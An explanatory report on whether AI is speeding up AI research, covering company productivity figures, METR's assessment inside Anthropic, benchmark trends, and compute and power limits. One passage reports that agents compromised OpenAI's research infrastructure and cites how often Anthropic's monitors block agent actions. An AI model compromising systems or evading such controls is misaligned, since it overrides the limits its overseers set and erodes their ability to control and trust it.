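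Wen and colleagues found that agents also did well on the problem of how to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

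To test judgment more directly, Anthropic reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Given only the work up to that point, various Claude models suggested a next step. Another Claude, which also had the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

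This choice of moments favored the models. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that one in ten of a researcher's decisions is a bad one. Someone who always followed the model instead would get a better next step in only about 24% of cases:

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

The model would win half the time only if about two thirds of a researcher's decisions were bad. The models could still be valuable as advisers if researchers can recognize good suggestions. The second set also eases the worry that Claude, as the judge, simply preferred Claude's ideas, because it would then have sided with people less often.

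### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes 30 hours, so the researcher can do a third more each week. If coding took no time at all, the researcher's output would only double.

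Progress also depends on compute. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, a third more labor makes progress only about 17% faster (1.33^0.55 ≈ 1.17), so doubling the speed of coding does surprisingly little to speed up research as a whole.

Under Amdahl's law in computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve made one calculation much faster, but this barely shortened training as a whole. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Claude now reviews code too, and Anthropic calculates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

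Compute also seems to be scarce at OpenAI. In August, security restrictions reduced the chips used for one kind of training on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. If researchers had lacked ideas rather than chips, more of the freed chips would probably have sat idle.

The 40-hour example may be too pessimistic because it assumes that code can't replace any other work. Even instant coding would then have let researchers write at most twice as much code, since each piece of code would still have required as much other work as before. The actual increase was eightfold. Some of the extra code may be useless, but some probably does replace other work. For instance, a researcher might run five versions of an experiment instead of spending a day deciding which one to try.

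Kwa allows for this by assuming that research output depends on code and other work as follows:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. Kwa also varied σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other research work. The answer hardly changed:

| σ | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
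|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers must have moved away from coding, and only an enormous speed-up could explain why they still produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they must have moved toward coding, and a much smaller speed-up could explain the increase. Anthropic could test this by publishing how its staff divide their time.

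All these figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold one, and one version of Kwa's model has output rising by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't otherwise have written, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Partly for this reason, a writer at the AI safety organization Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity might less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

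Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa leaves out work other than coding, so the estimate may be too low if AI also helps with that work.

The share of tasks that AI leads is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If the 26% of work led by Claude took people no time and nothing else changed, staff would finish their old workload in 74% of the time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

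A deeper problem, raised by a reader of Redwood Research's blog, is that AI changes what work a company does. For example, the engineer in charge of the 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April thought they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says that people use Claude for work of this kind that otherwise wouldn't have been done. The fixes made the product more reliable but didn't save four years of research.

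### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams on how much AI helps them. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most trivial extra work.

Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, with good reason. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's researchers have far better tools and much more practice, but people still find it hard to estimate how long today's work would have taken without AI.

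METR had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. Anthropic had used the survey in that report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion about risk because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

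Even an accurate fourfold figure wouldn't settle how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa uses it, gives 3.5-fold. If each relationship follows a simple power law like Greenblatt's, a fourfold uplift means very different things:

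| Source | Uplift needed to double progress | Progress with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula | 3.5-fold | 2.1 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8 times as fast |
| Anthropic | About 40-fold | 1.3 times as fast |

This is the dispute over compute bottlenecks again, and Anthropic's estimate implies a severe one.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

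A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models are improving and then ask why, as METR did at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

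The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data included unreleased models, which make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could believe this.

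The result also depends on how the researchers analyze the scores. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

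METR therefore gives a wider overall estimate, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and applies it only to well-specified tasks. Some news coverage left out that limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Starting from the 1.4 for all developers gives only 1.3, which is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

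The higher figure matches what we get from Kwa's estimate of research output. This is encouraging because one calculation starts from lines of code and the other from test scores, although both rely on Anthropic's data and a good deal of judgment. The match also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take a 40-fold uplift. If that were true, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require researchers to be about 17 times as productive, far more than they say they are.

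METR found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That last finding is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

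Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible.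 METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but Anthropic's own rules treat AI research as dramatically accelerated at a doubling. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

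### Figures that would reveal more

How a company divides its research budget between computing and wages would be better evidence about a takeoff than the share of code AI writes. If AI is replacing researchers, the share spent on computing should rise, although more spending on ordinary experiments would raise it too. OpenAI publishes what its researchers' use of agents would cost at customer prices, but not what it spends on wages or experiments.

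AI companies could also report how their researchers spend their time, since the work that still takes up their day is probably what limits progress. OpenAI has sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Sorting its employees' hours the same way would show where the bottlenecks are.

A third measure is how often AI systems evade or disable the controls on them, because a company that can't trust its agents may have to stop using them. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic reports that its monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 agent decisions in August. That figure doesn't measure how often agents behave dangerously, because monitors can miss harmful actions and block harmless ones.

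Anthropic also reports that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. The split between training, experiments and running agents would be more useful for estimating how fast a takeoff could be.

Companies have recently begun to share direct evidence of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had released its own record the month before. These records measure the results of research rather than the effort put into it, but they leave out everything a model learns in post-training.

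Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and check its measurements. If the evaluators could publish yearly totals for wages, experiments and agents alongside the capability scores, researchers could estimate whether each ECI point raises research productivity by roughly 15%, the increase a self-sustaining loop would need.

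## Whether public measures of AI progress show acceleration

Few people outside the AI companies can see how much research AI does there, but anyone can test the models the companies release. If a takeoff had begun, new models should be improving faster and faster. Public measures show that progress sped up in 2024, and some suggest that it sped up again in 2026, but they don't yet show that it keeps speeding up.

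### Three patterns that look alike at first

Fast progress isn't necessarily accelerating progress. Suppose we measure the best model's time horizon every six months, starting from one hour. The table shows three ways it might grow, in hours:

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
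| One-time change of pace | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Continuing acceleration | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

Under steady growth, the horizon doubles every six months. With a one-time change, it doubles every six months for the first year and quadruples every six months after that. Under continuing acceleration, it grows twofold in the first six months, threefold in the next six, then fourfold, and the multiple keeps rising, as it might in a takeoff. At 18 months, the last two rows stand at 16 and 24 hours, which are too close to distinguish with today's tests, so we would need about another year of data.

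AI could be contributing to research even if growth is steady. Naam points out that if improvements keep getting harder to find, companies may need better AI just to maintain the pace.

### Longer time horizons

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

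*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year on average from 2019 through 2025. Progress is clearly faster now, but much of the speedup happened some time ago. Tadepalli's figure for the years since 2023 was already one doubling every 131 days, or 4.3 months. The further drop to 3.6 months is small for such noisy data.

The estimates are noisiest for the best models. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, horizons take about 13 months to grow from the low end of that range to the high end. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test included few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long those tasks take people instead of timing them. The best models could also complete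 nearly all the tasks in the test.

A single result can therefore mislead even experts. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the previous record within three months, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison rough. Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the required success rate. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks it completed half the time, but on or slightly below it for tasks it completed 80% of the time.

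METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On its coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. They are also improving at work that is hard to score, but from a much lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and the doubling time doesn't cover this kind of judgment.

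Time horizons could also accelerate without help from AI-run research. Todd explains that an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a task lasting weeks might also manage one lasting months. One reader objected that junior programmers who can handle a task lasting weeks aren't necessarily ready to run a project lasting years. But if Todd's explanation is right, we could infer little from a sharp rise in the time horizon about how fast researchers are making discoveries.

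### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether such changes were real. The researchers tried eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a definite date, on each of four measures. They fitted each curve to data from earlier AI models and checked how well it predicted the next six months. A flexible curve can match almost any past data, so predicting new data is a harder test.

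A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted progress on three measures: the ECI, time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models began with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that kept getting steeper predicted progress nearly as well, so the data couldn't rule out continuing acceleration.

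The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have trained heavily for the programming and mathematics that dominate the other measures, but haven't focused their recent training on working under these limits. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too short a period to reveal a change.

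We can use Epoch AI's published scores to check whether the ECI has sped up again since 2024:

| From | To | Rise in score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 11.4 | 6 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 11.5 | 28 |

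Reasoning models improved at an almost constant pace until June 2026, as we would expect after a one-time change. Then *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen by only about 6 points over those five months.

The last row is much less certain than the others because it covers a short period, and Fable 5's score alone could be off by about 3 points either way. But GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later, so the result wasn't unique to one company's model.

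The record can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 change, because they weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's change might likewise have come from training reasoning models on a large scale, a year later than OpenAI did.

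This is a good reason not to count the two changes as a repeated acceleration of the whole field, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's recent progress. OpenAI's best score rose about 12 points between April and November 2026, or roughly 21 points a year, so the company may have sped up a second time.

### Pretraining loss

Models eventually get nearly everything right on a benchmark, but they can keep getting better at predicting text. At each point in a text, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

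*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

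*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old pace and about one year at the new pace. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each equal cut in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

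The speed-up looks dramatic partly because earlier progress was slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet the ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from post-training.

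In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much AI progress does not show up in loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the record score for such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A sevenfold speed-up in loss improvement therefore means that pretraining, which had contributed little at OpenAI for years, is contributing a lot again, not that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

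AI-run research could explain an acceleration in AI progress, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI fixed pretraining, it could use all those ideas at once, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use well. gw argues that this should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it.

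Better data may also have played a part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer methods. Because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, a model trained on more code of that kind would do better on this test without necessarily improving at anything else.

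Some of the change might come from the measurement. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the new tokens would have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast between the two periods. But this wouldn't explain the steep fall after February 2026.

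### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is making research faster, we might also see more discoveries. The METR study *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) looked for changes around January 2026 in public records of security flaws, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms.

The clearest change was in security. The table shows how many flaws people reported in some widely used software:

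| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by late June |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August |

In the records for cURL and OpenSSL, most of the increase in flaws is credited to AI. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. The number known to have been exploited rose far less than the total, though attackers may take months to exploit a new flaw.

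In mathematics, the researchers found that progress had probably accelerated, though the change was hard to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics almost doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers don't necessarily mean more important results. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which the researchers considered only weak evidence of acceleration. A counterexample found with Claude Fable showed that one of these, the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

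Algorithms are the most relevant of the three fields to a software intelligence explosion, and none of the seven algorithm series showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. AI contributed to records for training NanoGPT and a small image-recognition program, but its contributions weren't unusually large.

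Cunningham and Rush suggest several reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent much more on finding security flaws, for which Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in AI credits. AI may also be worse at improving algorithms, or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy is plausible because OpenAI's loss record later revealed progress that no public series had shown. Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 could help outsiders develop leading language models, so public projects may benefit less from AI than the company's own research.

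### Diminishing returns and the choice of scale

Naam argued in September that AI development has sharply diminishing returns despite its impressive numbers. He wrote that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress, and that the curves show no runaway acceleration. This was before the ECI record and OpenAI's loss data came out, but his point about resources still matters.

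Whether returns to compute are diminishing depends on how we measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each gain of 6.5 ECI points takes 2.7 times as much training compute. If a company starts with one unit of compute, the first 6.5 points require another 1.7 units, the next 4.6 and the third 12.4. The points gained per unit of compute therefore fall quickly, although the points gained per doubling stay constant. If we used time horizons instead, and they grew tenfold in a year when compute grew fourfold, returns would appear to be increasing.

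The choice of scale also affects whether progress seems to accelerate. In the first row of the opening table, the horizon rises by 1 hour, then 2, then 4, which looks like acceleration if we count hours but is steady progress if we count doublings.

The evidence for sudden speed-ups in 2024 and 2026 depends less on the scale than the evidence for a gradual acceleration does. If a score starts rising twice as fast on a certain date, it also does so on any smoothly stretched version of the scale, because the scale is stretched by the same amount just before and just after that date. A sudden change in the tests or the data could still look like a speed-up.

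### Why the curves don't identify a cause

The same speed-up could have different causes. By Greenblatt's rough formula, the pace of research progress doubles if research labor grows 3.5-fold, which AI agents might make possible, or if labor stays the same and research compute grows 4.7-fold. Someone who saw only benchmark scores couldn't tell which had happened. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but only after examining the company's internal data on staff and computing power.

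The date of a speed-up is weak evidence of whether AI agents caused it. They can't have caused the one in 2024, but by 2026 they were doing a substantial share of the work. However, companies were also training larger models, using better data and finishing older research projects at the time. A new model also reflects months of earlier work, so the agents available on its release date may have contributed little to it.

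Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a real speed-up in AI progress strengthens the case for an intelligence explosion, whatever caused the speed-up. Either AI labor was responsible, which means AI adds more to research than skeptics thought, or the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but thinks a shortage of compute could still prevent one.

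The second part of this argument is weaker if the gains came from a source that will soon run out. If OpenAI has mostly been using up a backlog of ideas, its models' loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale training of reasoning models, its models' scores should keep rising along the new, steeper straight line. If AI-run research is the main cause and the feedback loop is strong enough, progress should speed up again with later generations of models, even without faster growth in compute or staff.

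## Computing power, electricity and money

An intelligence explosion through software alone would need chips to run AI researchers and their experiments, and money to pay for those chips. The leading companies already have a great deal of both. A takeoff that also changed the physical economy would need many more chips, along with factories and power stations that take years to build.

### How many AI researchers today's chips could run

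Chan and colleagues got their figure of 20 million AI researchers by dividing OpenAI's output, about 10 trillion tokens a day, by half a million tokens for each day of research. The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated OpenAI's output from its chips in 2025. The company was running its models on computing power equal to about 480,000 H100 chips, enough for roughly 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message traffic implied about 20 trillion. The 10 trillion that Chan and colleagues use is therefore cautious.

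It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method:

| Measure of a day's work | Amount | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Models' output on AI research tasks of up to eight hours (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| Speed of human thought, at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
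| GPT-5's output on METR's software tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain (an older approach) | 10^15 calculations a second | 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined thinking speed and METR's tasks to reach a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Epoch AI put the price of GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens, so half a million tokens cost $5, very little for a day of expert research. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, even though people still do part of the work.

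At $10 per million, 10 trillion tokens are worth $100 million. If each AI researcher used $600 of tokens a day, OpenAI could run about 170,000 of them. At $7,000 a day each, it could run about 14,000, not many more than the roughly 10,000 people that Epoch AI estimated all the leading AI companies employed in 2025. The comparison is rough because prices differ between models and OpenAI has added many chips since. Still, the AI workforce could be a thousand times smaller than the headline figure if expert-level research takes a lot of computing.

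The high cost might not last long. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. At that pace, an AI that initially cost a hundred times what Chan and colleagues assume would fall to their assumed cost in about two years, or sooner if AI had already sped up research.

### How companies divide their chips

AI systems doing research also need chips for experiments. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and used about 44% of them to run its models. That left about 620,000 for training and experiments. If 20 million AI researchers shared these equally, each would get about 45 minutes a day on a single H100. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent one training method. OpenAI could have supplied enough chip time for about 5,000 projects of that size a day if it had done no other training.

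Only a small part of research compute produces the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before going public:

| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
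| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, model-generated training data, and models the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money, because companies keep their chips busier during them than during experiments.

Anthropic split its compute spending between research and customers in a similar way to OpenAI. Epoch AI infers from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion, or about 40% of the total, on running models for customers.

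No company publishes the share of its computing power that goes to its own agents. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't continue for long. Even if the agents used only 1% of OpenAI's chips today, seven more doublings would take more chips than the company has.

OpenAI could create a large AI workforce while still serving customers. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenth of the chips that run its models would support 2 million AI researchers. Moving chips to experiments would help much less. Even if OpenAI stopped serving customers altogether, research would have only about 1.8 times as many chips as before, which by Greenblatt's rough formula would make progress about 30% faster.

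A company could also use its experimental chips to shorten a final training run. A run that normally takes three months on a tenth of the research chips would take nine days on all of them, if it could use them efficiently. The run would probably take longer than that, because many steps can't start until earlier ones finish. The company would also have to pause its experiments during the run.

A company with a promising lead could rent more chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of it serves customers other than the leading AI developers. Epoch AI also notes that SpaceX already rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Renting is much faster than building, but it can be expensive.

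### How quickly the supply of chips grows

Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months. Epoch AI says it grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that total capacity, as opposed to new sales, was doubling every seven months.

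Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100 equivalents, more than the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in all its data centers at the end of 2025.

The capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing power rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power now does about 1.8 times as much agent work. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in the supply of tokens at three- to fourfold a year and growth in demand at about tenfold. If a takeoff began during such a shortage, AI researchers would be competing for chips with customers willing to pay a lot for them.

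New chips take time to arrive even after a company has found the money. In early 2026, investors began assembling the financing for more than a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. They expect to release the money in about 16 stages over slightly more than a year, as the equipment arrives, and to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Buildings take longer. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A year-long takeoff would therefore have to run almost entirely on chips and buildings that companies had ordered before it began.

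Location matters for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site provides limited evidence about a whole country, but the Chinese company MiniMax also spent less than 3% as much on research compute as OpenAI did. A Chinese company whose software was as good as an American rival's could run far fewer AI researchers and experiments. It could still catch up by copying methods that others had paid to discover.

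### Electricity

AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York State. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, while its electrical capacity has doubled every ten. Computing power therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and electrical capacity 2.3-fold, so computing power per watt improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Most of the growth in computing power requires more electricity.

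Electricity needs are manageable for a software intelligence explosion, because the chips it would run on already have power, but they would be very hard to meet for a takeoff that needed a hundred times as many chips. If AI draws 30 gigawatts today, a hundredfold expansion with today's chips would take 3,000 gigawatts, not far below the world's current average electricity use. More efficient chips would reduce this, but at the current rate of improvement, a tenfold reduction would take about seven years.

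Data center construction is limited more by the supply of sites with power than by the supply of land. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that developers compete for sites that already have a large grid connection, permits and a contractor ready to build. Fluidstack, which supplies data centers to Anthropic, is therefore working with several developers at five sites with a total of 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. The sites can be built in parallel, but each needs its own grid connection and permits, so a slow grid operator or local opposition can delay it.

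Cunningham and colleagues say that electricity, capital and overall economic growth could limit future growth in compute. They add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI even if self-sustaining acceleration became technically possible.

### How sales pay for the next models

A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps to produce a better model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year.

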